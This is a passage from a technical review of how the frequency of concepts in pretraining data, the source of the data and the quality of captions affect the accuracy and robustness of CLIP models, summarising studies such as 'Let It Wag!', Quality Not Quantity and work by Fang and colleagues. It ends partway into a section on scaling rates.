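Larger models seem to be narrowing the gap between their accuracy on ImageNet and on "Let It Wag!". Among them, each additional point on ImageNet went with 1.58 additional points on "Let It Wag!", according to the researchers' fitted line. This is partly because a model that already classifies about 80% of ImageNet correctly has more room to improve on the harder test. The models also differ in training data as well as size, so it helps to look at one corpus at a time. With LAION-2B, the gap was 24.8 points for ViT-B/32, 24.2 for ViT-L/14 and 16.6 for ViT-bigG/14, which has 2.5 billion parameters. With OpenAI's data, the gap did not narrow; it was 29.8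 points for ViT-B/32 and 30.2 for ViT-L/14. However, OpenAI's largest model here is much smaller than LAION's.

The corpus mattered at least as much as model size. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ViT-L/14 models trained on different data.

| Corpus | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-400M | 75.54 | 45.31 | 30.23 |
| LAION-400M | 72.74 | 46.59 | 26.15 |
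| LAION-2B | 75.25 | 51.03 | 24.22 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 76.20 | 52.78 | 23.42 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 79.17 | 57.48 | 21.69 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.21 | 63.04 | 16.17 |

The models trained on WIT-400M and LAION-2B are almost equally good on ImageNet, but the LAION-2B model is 5.7 points better on rare concepts. The models trained on DataComp-1B and the larger MetaCLIP corpus also tie on ImageNet, but the one whose corpus has fewer pairs is 5.6 points better on rare concepts. Models with similar ImageNet scores can therefore differ substantially on rare concepts.

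The researchers picked these concepts because they were rare in LAION-400M, which should put models trained on that corpus at a disadvantage, but the ViT-L/14 trained on it did slightly better than OpenAI's. Outsiders can't count the images of finches or letter openers in WIT-400M, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's model had fewer examples or learned less from the ones it had.

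## Is frequency the cause, and does the trend apply to whole corpora?

Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, so comparing them with common ones can't show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from frequency. The claim that models need exponentially more data depends on the assumptions that frequency matters most and that a trend across the concepts in one corpus will hold when the whole corpus grows.

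### Averages and individual concepts

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted how often captions mention each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and compared the counts with the accuracy of 41 publicly available CLIP models on each category. Udandarao and colleagues had averaged concepts in groups, but this study kept the categories separate and used Spearman's correlation, which measures whether more frequent categories tend to rank higher in accuracy. The correlation was weak. It was lower than for conventional classifiers, which learn from category labels, and shrank further as the corpora grew.

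The two findings are compatible. When Wen and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of categories, the rare categories did worse, but accuracy varied widely within each group.

In YFCC15M, 29 ImageNet categories matched fewer than ten captions each. A CLIP model trained on that corpus averaged 48% accuracy across all 29 and got at least half the test photographs right in 12 of them. It got every photograph right in one category with three matching captions, and none in another category with one matching caption. In the earlier study, concepts with 1 to 10 image-text pairs in YFCC15M averaged only 20% to 25% accuracy, though over a wider range of tests.

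Some of these counts are probably too low. "Potter's wheel" matched only one caption, but the 15 million Flickr photographs probably include more than one potter's wheel, and the model scored 72% on it. Random counting errors would weaken a trend rather than create one, but systematic errors by RAM++, the image tagger in the earlier study, are a more serious concern.

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, avoided that problem by counting only captions. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each concept, searched LAION's captions for all of them, and used Llama 2 to discard irrelevant matches, such as captions about Tiger Woods when the concept was the animal. Accuracy was still lower on average for rarer concepts, both on ImageNet and on eight other tests. Wen and colleagues found that their simpler word counts agreed well with these counts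 on most tests, with a test of textures as the main exception. Miscounting is therefore unlikely to explain the trend.

The 100% limit on accuracy matters little within the range the study measured, where most group averages lay between 12% and 77%. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* fitted individual retrieval queries with logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The relationship with frequency was nearly linear for most models and flattened for the best ones as Recall@10 approached 100%.

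### Are rare concepts just harder?

A stronger objection is that some categories are harder to distinguish than others. Wen and colleagues examined the categories on which models failed. Models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs could hardly tell those categories from most others, while models trained on at least 400 million pairs confused them only with a few close neighbours. More training data can't fix some of these confusions because there is no real distinction to learn. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

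But difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues found that frequency was only weakly related to accuracy for the large models on most of their tests. The relationship was stronger for bird species, flowers and satellite images. A test of only birds compares warblers with other birds rather than with unrelated objects, which removes much of the difference in difficulty, though some birds are still harder to identify than others. If difficulty alone produced the trend, the trend should have been weaker in such a test.

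Wen and colleagues also investigated why CLIP models handle rare categories better than conventional classifiers do. A conventional classifier compares each photograph with every category at every training step, so common categories constantly compete with rare ones. A CLIP model compares each photograph only with the captions in the current batch. In a small captioned version of ImageNet, a batch of 1,024 pairs included about 600 of the 1,000 categories. When the researchers trained a conventional classifier with a random subset of the categories at each step, its predictions favoured common categories much less, and subsets of around 100 categories worked best. More descriptive captions, larger corpora and pairs about other subjects also made CLIP models less sensitive to category frequency.

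This protection has limits. In one experiment, the researchers cut the rare categories in a set of about 450,000 pairs to one or zero examples each. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those categories. A model that started with OpenAI's trained text encoder did much better, presumably because that encoder had already learned the categories' names from WIT-400M.

### Changing the name or the number of examples

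Changing frequency while keeping the test photographs the same gives better evidence of cause. Parashar and colleagues did this without retraining, by replacing category names with synonyms that were more common in LAION's captions. "Cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as frequent. With a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. Over nine tests, accuracy rose by 4.4 points for the rarest fifth of the concepts and by 2.1 points for the rest.

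The photographs did not change, so their difficulty can't account for the improvement. But the more common names may also be clearer. For example, the researchers replaced "thorn apple", a flower, with "datura", which a model is unlikely to mistake for a fruit. On ImageNet, where OpenAI had already improved the category names by hand, the gain was only 0.7 points. The experiment shows that the name matters and that some apparently rare concepts have many examples under another name, but not what effect adding examples would have.

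Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, came closer by changing how often models saw different kinds of images. They sorted a web corpus into clusters of similar images, such as tennis matches or views of the sea, and chose the number of samples from each cluster with this formula:

$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

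*c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of pairs in cluster *i*, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the number of samples drawn from it in one training pass, and *T* is the total for all clusters. An *α* of 1 keeps the original mix, and an *α* of 0 gives every cluster the same number of samples. Every model in the table trained on 106 million samples, so only the mix differed. The second column shows how many samples a cluster of 1 million pairs contributes for each sample from a cluster of 1,000.

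| *α* | Samples from the large cluster per sample from the small one | ImageNet accuracy (%) | "Let It Wag!" accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,000,000 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 251 | 36.4 | 15.6 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.0 | 1 | 38.5 | 19.5 |

Making the mix more even raised accuracy on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" from 13.4% to 20.2%. In a longer run, changing *α* from 1 to 0.2 raised accuracy on rare concepts from 36.2% to 46.5%, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 3 points.

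This is good evidence that the mix of training samples affects accuracy on rare concepts, but weaker evidence about any single concept, because Liang and colleagues changed thousands of clusters at once and a cluster may include several concepts. The extra samples from small clusters were also mostly repeats, so the result is about how often a model sees rare images, not how many different ones it sees. Adding only image-text pairs of wrens to a corpus and retraining would test the original claim more directly.

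### Drawings and unusual company

A simple count treats all examples of a concept as equally useful. But a thousand other cartoons may help a model recognize a cartoon of a dog more than a thousand photographs of dogs would.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested how much CLIP models depend on training images that closely resemble the test images. They combined a deduplicated half of LAION-400M with ImageNet's training photographs. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they removed every image that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on the drawings only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Conventional models trained on ImageNet would reach about 14% if they matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, so close lookalikes explain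 only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The corpus still contained many other drawings. In the follow-up study *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated corpus, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. About 12 million remained even after the earlier study removed close matches to six ImageNet tests.

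A CLIP model trained on 57 million pairs with only photographs did noticeably worse on renditions. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can recognise a sketch of a dog without training on a very similar sketch, but that its training data must include plenty of drawings, whatever their subject. Concept frequency doesn't capture this, because a corpus could contain a million photographs of dogs and no drawings.

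What else is in the picture matters too. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied pairs of words that appear in LAION-400M's captions. They used only words with more than 10,000 occurrences, so none was rare. For each pair they calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

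The numerator is the probability that both words appear in a caption, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Suppose "broom" appears in one caption in 1,000 and "kitchen" in one in 100. By chance, they would appear together in one caption in 100,000. If they appear together in one in 10,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.3. PMI therefore measures how often two words appear together after accounting for how common each one is.

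Qu and Xie used an image generator to make 200,000 scenes, each combining an ImageNet category with another object. A ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M was about 14 percentage points more accurate at identifying the category in the 5% of scenes with the highest PMI than in the 5% with the lowest. Across four models, the gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

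The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The model gets each picture either right or wrong, so this must be a correlation between averages, which has the same weakness as the correlations in the frequency study. The generator may also be worse at drawing things that rarely appear together, so Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, but a 10-point gap remained. This is good evidence that many examples of a concept aren't enough if they all show it in the same surroundings.

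The results in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* seem to suggest the opposite. The researchers selected test examples from MS-COCO and Flickr30K whose objects all appeared in the training corpus, but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the image-retrieval examples, depending on the corpus. The models ranked the right image in their top ten nearly as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones.

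The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted success. For *n* objects, this is the *n*th root of the product of their frequencies. If one object appears in a million pairs and another in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. One rare object therefore lowers the prediction sharply, as it should if the model has to recognise every object.

Several differences could explain the conflict with Qu and Xie's results. In the retrieval test, a combination counted as new if its objects never all appeared together, even if every pair did. A man, a dog, a frisbee and a bench might count as new, even though men often appear with dogs. The test photographs also showed real scenes, while many of Qu and Xie's combinations were deliberately unusual. Finding the right image among the top ten is also easier than ranking the right category first. Together,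 the results suggest that CLIP models can recombine familiar objects, but less reliably when the combination is unusual.

### From one concept to a whole corpus

Even if frequency were the only cause, a trend across concepts would not automatically apply to corpus size. As an illustration, suppose that accuracy on each concept follows the log-linear trend exactly. If concept *c* makes up a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of a corpus with *N* pairs, its frequency is *p<sub>c</sub>N*, so

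$$\text{accuracy}_c = a + b\log_{10}(p_cN) = a + b\log_{10}p_c + b\log_{10}N$$

Averaging over a test with *K* equally weighted concepts gives

$$\text{average accuracy} = a + \frac{b}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log_{10}p_c + b\log_{10}N$$

If the mix stays the same, only the last term changes, and each tenfold increase in corpus size adds *b* points to the average. If a corpus grows tenfold without gaining any wormsnakes, their share falls to a tenth of what it was. The changes in *p<sub>c</sub>* and *N* cancel out, and accuracy on wormsnakes doesn't change.

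Real concepts also reach a point where more examples barely help, so the next table caps accuracy at 80%. It uses invented values of *a* = 20 and *b* = 10. The last column is for a test with eight common concepts, one uncommon and one rare.

| Pairs in the corpus | Common concept (1 pair in 1,000) | Uncommon concept (1 in 100,000) | Rare concept (1 in 10 million) | Average for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
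| 100 million | 70 | 50 | 30 | 64 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 60 | 40 | 74 |
| 10 billion | 80 | 70 | 50 | 76 |
| 100 billion | 80 | 80 | 60 | 78 |

The test average rises by 10 points in the first step and by 2 in each later step, while the rare concept gains 10 points in every step. A test of mostly common concepts can therefore level off long before a model has learned the rare ones.

The LAION results roughly fit this pattern. Parashar and colleagues compared ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The model trained on the larger corpus was 5.8 points more accurate on the rarest fifth of ImageNet categories (61.0% compared with 55.2%) and 3.2 points more accurate on the rest (68.0% compared with 64.8%). The rare categories had more room to improve, but their error also fell by a larger proportion (13% compared with 9%). Judging by the two models' overall accuracy, the LAION-2B model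 probably also trained for longer, so corpus size may not account for all of either gain.

The illustration does much worse at predicting the size of the gains. For ViT-L/14 on LAION-400M, the difference across concepts was 5.9 points per tenfold increase in frequency. If *b* were 5.9 for the whole corpus, going from 80 million to 400 million pairs would add 4.1 points, and going on to 2.3 billion would add another 4.5. In the longest runs, average accuracy on 35 classification tasks rose by 7.1 points and then 1.8, so the prediction is too low for the first step and too high for the second.

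One reason is that *a* isn't constant, since a larger corpus can raise accuracy on a concept without adding examples of it. This could make the first gain larger than predicted. Another reason is that the training runs had a fixed length. A model that trains on 34 billion samples sees a concept that appears in one in a million samples about 34,000 times, whichever corpus it uses. A larger corpus only makes more of those examples distinct, which may add little once there is enough variety.

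The results from Google's WebLI-100B corpus are similar. ImageNet accuracy levelled off at 10 billion pairs, while retrieval in Telugu kept improving. But Telugu retrieval gained 23.3 points from the first tenfold increase in data and 7.8 from the second, so even a rare language didn't show the constant gains in the table. A smaller model trained on DataComp-1B scored higher on ImageNet, so the plateau also can't be a fixed limit set by the number of examples of each concept.

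### "Has generative AI already peaked?"

The study by Udandarao and colleagues reached a much wider audience in 2024 through a video from Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. In the video, whose title raised the question of whether generative AI had already peaked, Mike Pound discussed the study as evidence of diminishing returns. In an online discussion of the video, one commenter concluded that the current generation of generative models had peaked and would be "a dead end". Others took the study to mean that human-level AI was unlikely without major new algorithms. Some disagreed, pointing out that there are ways to improve AI without making models bigger.

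The data can't support the claim that generative AI has peaked. A log-linear trend has diminishing returns but no peak. The study also compared concepts within already-trained models, so it didn't measure whether newer models were improving. It included no language models and didn't test general reasoning.

The paper's abstract leaves out the qualification "on a concept", which probably encouraged the broader reading. The results support the narrower conclusion that collecting more web pairs with the same mix is likely to be an inefficient way to improve performance on rare concepts.

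There are also other ways to improve accuracy on "Let It Wag!". In the longer run by Liang and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 scored 46.5%, slightly above the 45.3% of OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14, after training on about a seventeenth as many samples. A data filtering network had selected the smaller model's training corpus of 130 million pairs.

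## At equal size, how much does the source of the data matter?

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues trained one CLIP model on their 15-million-pair subset of YFCC100M and another on the same number of pairs from WIT-400M, OpenAI's private corpus. Both models used a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained for 32 epochs. Their average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% for YFCC and 30.0% for WIT-400M, but their results on individual tests sometimes differed widely.

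The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last two columns, which are not zero-shot, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of each test's labelled examples.

| Test | Zero-shot, YFCC | Zero-shot, WIT-400M | Trained classifier, YFCC | Trained classifier, WIT-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 48.6 | 21.7 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| Bird species | 19.9 | 4.5 | 47.4 | 35.3 |
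| ImageNet | 31.3 | 27.6 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Human actions | 22.9 | 32.0 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Car models | 3.8 | 10.9 | 31.4 | 50.3 |

Both image encoders could tell flowers apart, since the trained classifiers scored about 90% or more. The 27-point gap in zero-shot accuracy therefore probably arises mostly because the WIT-400M model had not learned to connect the names with the right flowers. For cars, however, the gap is wider with a trained classifier, so the YFCC model's image encoder seems not to capture the visual details either.

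Radford and colleagues speculate that each model did better on subjects that were more common in its data, since Flickr users photograph many birds and flowers, while cars appear to be common in WIT-400M. The link between concept frequency and accuracy makes this plausible. YFCC supplies 3.7% of WIT-400M, but this overlap is too small to hide a large difference between the two sources.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" concluded that CLIP could use any reasonably filtered collection of pairs, and that the main advantage of WIT-400M was its size. The average results are consistent with this, but training on the Flickr data worked much better for identifying flowers.

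### Six sources and four variants of ImageNet

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on image-text pairs from six sources and tested them on ImageNet and four variants of it. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

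A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the variants too, which makes it hard to tell whether a source helps with drawings in particular. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori, Dave and colleagues, offers a way around this. Plot each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on a variant, and models trained on ImageNet fall close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

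$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{accuracy on the variant}-\beta(\text{accuracy on ImageNet})$$

Here *β* is the accuracy the line predicts on the variant. Suppose ordinary models that score 60% on ImageNet score 25% on drawings. A CLIP model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 45% on drawings would have an effective robustness of 20 points.

Nguyen and colleagues trained several models per source, varying the number of pairs and the length of training, and found that each source's models fell on their own line. The last column of the table lists the variants on which they singled out a source as especially good.

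| Source | Pairs (millions) | Origin | Especially good on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 14.8 | Flickr | – |
| LAION | 15.5 | Common Crawl | ImageNet-R |
| CC12M | 9.6 | Alt-text on web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 11.9 | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15.5 | A stock-image site | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch |
| Wikipedia-based WIT | 5.0 | Wikipedia | – |

No source was best on everything, and careful curation did not guarantee a good result, as Wikipedia shows. On ImageNet-V2 all six sources followed the same line, presumably because its photographs are similar to ImageNet's. Image style probably explains some of the other differences. Many of the Shutterstock samples reproduced in the paper have captions such as "Vector illustration", so models trained on Shutterstock probably saw many drawings, whereas RedCaps consists mostly of ordinary photographs.

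*Quality Not Quantity* shows these results as graphs, while *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) gives numbers for much smaller sets. A CLIP-style model trained on 375,000 YFCC pairs scored 37.8% on a test of 100 ImageNet categories, and one trained on 454,000 LAION pairs scored 40.2%. On variants of that test, they averaged 15.9% and 24.4% respectively. The LAION set is a fifth larger, but that can hardly explain an 8.5-point lead on the variants when the lead on the original test is only 2.4 points.

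### What changes when a source supplies more pairs?

If the source determines the line, adding pairs from the same source should move a model along it. An experiment in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) supports this. Models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pairs all followed roughly the same line on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

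The line doesn't show how quickly error falls as training pairs are added. Nguyen and colleagues drew random subsets of 1 million to 15 million pairs from their sources and trained three models on each. The rate varied a good deal between sources, and for a given source it also depended on the test. LAION and CC12M had similar lines but performed differently when the subsets were small. A source with a high line could therefore still need more pairs than another to reach a given accuracy. The researchers did little tuning for these runs, so the rates are rough.

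They expect their findings to hold for larger corpora, partly because other groups' models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same line as OpenAI's. But those groups did not have WIT-400M and trained on other data, so if the source sets the line, their models should often have followed a different one. The LAION experiment is better evidence because it changed only the size of the corpus.

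Using ImageNet as the reference is also a problem because, as Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, it resembles the training data of some models much more than that of others. A model trained on LAION could lie above the line because it is unusually weak on ImageNet rather than unusually good at drawings. When they controlled for accuracy on several reference tests covering the different kinds of training data, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models diminished. The objection also applies to comparisons between sources. A high line means that a source is better for drawings than its ImageNet score would suggest, but does not necessarily mean that it is the best source for drawings.

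### Mixing sources

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, mixing sources gave intermediate robustness and did not combine strengths such as RedCaps's on odd angles and Shutterstock's on drawings. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION followed a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs did not move the line. Changing the proportions while keeping the total at 15 million moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each variant than the best single source for that variant.

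Training a separate model on each source and averaging the models' outputs gave the same lines. Developers could use this method to predict the effect of adding a source without training a new model on the whole mixture.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the compromise. They consider a simple task with two categories, in which each example is a list of *d* numbers. In each source, the two categories differ along some direction *θ* plus random noise. In test *k*, they differ along the direction *θ<sub>k</sub>*. For large *n* and *d*, a simple classifier trained on *n* examples has the accuracy

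$$\text{accuracy}_k=\Phi\left(\cos(\theta_k,\theta)\,\rho_k\,\frac{\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The cosine measures how well the source's direction matches the test's. *ρ* and *ρ<sub>k</sub>* measure how clearly the categories stand out from the noise in the source and in the test, and *ξ* measures the randomness added by the training method. Undoing Φ for two tests and dividing gives

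$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_1)}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

The number of examples and the training method cancel out. The right-hand side is the slope of the line, and it depends on the training data only through the direction *θ*.

A mixture's direction is the weighted average of its sources' directions, so its slope lies between theirs. In a hypothetical example, the first test uses photographs, the second uses drawings, and both are equally noisy. Source A's direction has a photograph component of 4 and a drawing component of 1, for a slope of 0.25. Source B's components are 4 and 3, for a slope of 0.75. A half-and-half mixture has components of 4 and 2, for a slope of 0.5. If models trained on each dataset all get 84% of the photographs right, the model trained on A gets 60% of the drawings right, compared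 with 77% for B and 69% for the mixture.

The argument shows that a very simple learner would produce a compromise, but it does less to explain CLIP. The simple learner has only one direction in which to store what it knows, so it has to average, while a neural network could in principle learn separate features for photographs and drawings. The experiments are a better reason to expect compromises, at least for models of this size.

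A lower line also doesn't mean lower accuracy, as these results from *Caption supervision enables robust learners* show. The last column gives accuracy on the variants divided by accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training data | Pairs | 100 ImageNet categories (%) | Average on variants (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 124,000 | 57.4 | 21.7 | 0.38 |
| LAION | 454,000 | 40.2 | 24.4 | 0.61 |
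| Both | 578,000 | 58.3 | 31.7 | 0.54 |

Measured by the ratio, the model trained on both LAION and ImageNet photographs was less robust than the one trained on LAION alone. Yet it was more accurate on the variants than the models trained on either source alone. Nguyen and colleagues advise against simply sampling from every available source, which makes sense when the total number of pairs is fixed and one source is clearly better for the purpose. When the extra pairs increase the total, the combined model may still be more useful, even if it is less robust.

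### Pictures or words?

A source supplies both images and text, and either could explain its effect. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the two. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of them. This let them train a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels.

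On most of the variants, the models trained on sentences and those trained on labels followed about the same line, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Learning from sentences instead of labels therefore did not make the models more robust when the photographs were the same.

The text did matter for accuracy. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet with the original Flickr text. When the researchers replaced that text with "A photo of a" followed by the category name, accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. The Flickr text already included the category name for 94% of the photographs, so most of the gain probably came from removing the other words. Filtering the original pairs for English captions left 367,000 pairs, and accuracy fell to 26.5%.

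These models had trained on ImageNet's own photographs, so their scores aren't zero-shot, and they scored too low on drawings to reveal much (the one trained on Flickr text got 2.7%). Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with YFCC's 15 million pairs. They first trained an image encoder with SimCLR, which uses no text and teaches a network to match two distorted copies of the same picture. They then trained the encoder further on the 1.7 million photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet category, using those names as labels. The encoder reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the variants. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

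Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness remained when training used hardly any language, which is good evidence that it came from the variety of the photographs. The researchers also tried over a hundred combinations of prompts and several training methods similar to CLIP's, and neither explained the robustness. They think text is useful mainly because it lets people collect varied images without labelling them.

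*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which feature of CLIP makes it robust, and the small experiments in *Caption supervision enables robust learners* had mixed results. Training on labels gave a higher ratio than training on captions when all the images came from ImageNet (0.42 compared with 0.38), but captions did better with 2.4 million images, mostly from YFCC (0.41 compared with 0.33).

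More recent work supports the importance of image style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets built to contain particular styles. Models performed better on an unfamiliar style if they had trained on several other styles than if they had trained only on natural images. Overlap between the styles also affected performance. But training on some categories in the tested style did not reliably improve performance on the remaining categories, and sometimes made it worse than not training on that style at all. Adding a few drawings to a corpus of photographs may therefore not be enough for a model to perform well on drawings in general.

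### What makes a caption useful?

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois et al., 2022) compared MS-COCO, Conceptual Captions and unfiltered YFCC at equal sizes. It evaluated each model by training simple classifiers on its image vectors for 12 tests, so the results measure what the image encoder learned rather than zero-shot accuracy.

SimCLR models, which learn without captions, averaged 56.0% when trained on about 100,000 images from MS-COCO, 55.9% with Conceptual Captions and 55.5% with YFCC, so the three sets of images were about equally useful. CLIP models trained on the same images with their captions averaged 57.5% with MS-COCO, 53.1% with Conceptual Captions and 34.7% with YFCC, so nearly all of the difference must come from the captions.

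Many captions don't describe the picture. People who write captions for MS-COCO follow instructions to describe the important parts of a scene, and produce sentences like "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard." Flickr users often write about the occasion instead. To test whether this caused the gap, the researchers used BLIP, a model that writes captions, to produce new ones for the same images. The YFCC model's average rose from 34.7% to 54.8%, and the Conceptual Captions model's from 53.1% to 53.7%. This is a clean test of caption quality because the images stayed the same, although BLIP's captions also bring in knowledge from its own training data.

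Captions can also be inconsistent, for example by calling the same thing a "car" in one place and a "motorcar" in another. Santurkar and colleagues made artificial captions for MS-COCO from its lists of the objects in each image. Captions that named every object, always by the same word, gave an average of 59.2%. Leaving out some objects lowered it to 57.7%, and varying the words as well lowered it to 56.6%. Single human captions gave 57.5%, less than the complete and consistent artificial ones. But choosing at random among five human captions for each image during training raised the average to 61.3%, so variety helps if the model sees several descriptions of the same image.

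The disadvantage of poor captions shrank as the sets grew. The table gives the CLIP models' average accuracy in percent.

| Pairs | Conceptual Captions | YFCC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 53.1 | 34.7 | 18.4 |
| 200,000 | 57.0 | 39.5 | 17.5 |
| 500,000 | 60.7 | 58.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 million | 65.3 | 63.9 | 1.4 |

YFCC's sudden jump between 200,000 and 500,000 pairs suggests that training had barely worked on the smaller sets. YFCC's captions were still a handicap at 500,000 pairs, where BLIP's captions raised its average from 58.8% to 61.8%. The narrowing gap fits OpenAI's finding that 15 million YFCC pairs, filtered for natural English, matched WIT-400M on average.

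### Retrieval can reverse the ranking

The comparisons above all used classification tests. For retrieval, the best evidence comes from larger models. The table combines scores that Nezhurina and colleagues list for ViT-L/14 models with Cherti and colleagues' results for LAION. Each model trained on about 13 billion samples. Retrieval scores are image-retrieval Recall@5 on MS-COCO, in percent.

| Corpus | ImageNet accuracy (%) | MS-COCO image retrieval |
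|---|---|---|
| WIT-400M | 75.5 | 60.0 |
| LAION-400M | 73.1 | 68.4 |
| LAION-2B | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 79.2 | 71.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 69.9 |
| DFN-2B | 81.4 | 73.2 |

WIT-400M and LAION-400M are almost the same size, and the models trained on them were similar in size and amount of training. OpenAI's model, trained on WIT-400M, scored about 2 points higher on ImageNet than the LAION-400M model but about 8 points lower on retrieval. Someone who compared the corpora only on ImageNet would therefore choose the worse one for image search.

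The reason isn't clear. OpenAI chose pairs whose text contained a term from its list, which might favour text that names an object over text that describes a scene, while LAION's similarity filter might do the opposite. But MetaCLIP uses OpenAI's rule and does better at retrieval than LAION. MetaCLIP has six times as many pairs as WIT-400M, but going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B added less than a point, so size is unlikely to be the main reason. The cause may be the websites OpenAI used, which it did not name.

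The most careful recent comparison is also by Nezhurina and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes on 1.4 billion pairs each from Re-LAION and DataComp, with little repetition. DataComp gave better results on ImageNet, while the two were about equal on MS-COCO image retrieval, with Re-LAION slightly ahead. Liang and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that DataComp had a clear advantage over LAION-400M in classification but not in retrieval on MS-COCO and Flickr30K. One would expect this pattern, since DataComp's selection rules favour images similar to ImageNet's.

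Even within Flickr, the choice of data can affect retrieval more than classification. *LiT* trained text encoders to match an already trained image encoder. Training on all of YFCC100M worked about as well for classification as training on the 15 million pairs OpenAI selected from it. For retrieval, the full collection was better when the text came only from titles or only from tags. This is not an equal-size comparison, because the full collection is much larger.

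The exception is DFN, which beat both Re-LAION and DataComp on both tasks when Nezhurina and colleagues trained on 1.4 billion pairs from it. Those runs were shorter, with at most about 300 million samples. DFN's filter was also trained on ImageNet and MS-COCO data, which gave the corpus an advantage.

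## Do some corpora yield faster improvement than others?

A corpus that gives better results in one experiment may lose its lead in a larger one if accuracy rises more slowly with scale than it does on another corpus. To compare rates of improvement, researchers train many models on each corpus and fit a curve to each set of results. Cherti and colleagues did this for LAION and WIT-400M in 2022, and Nezhurina and colleagues did it for three public corpora in 2025.

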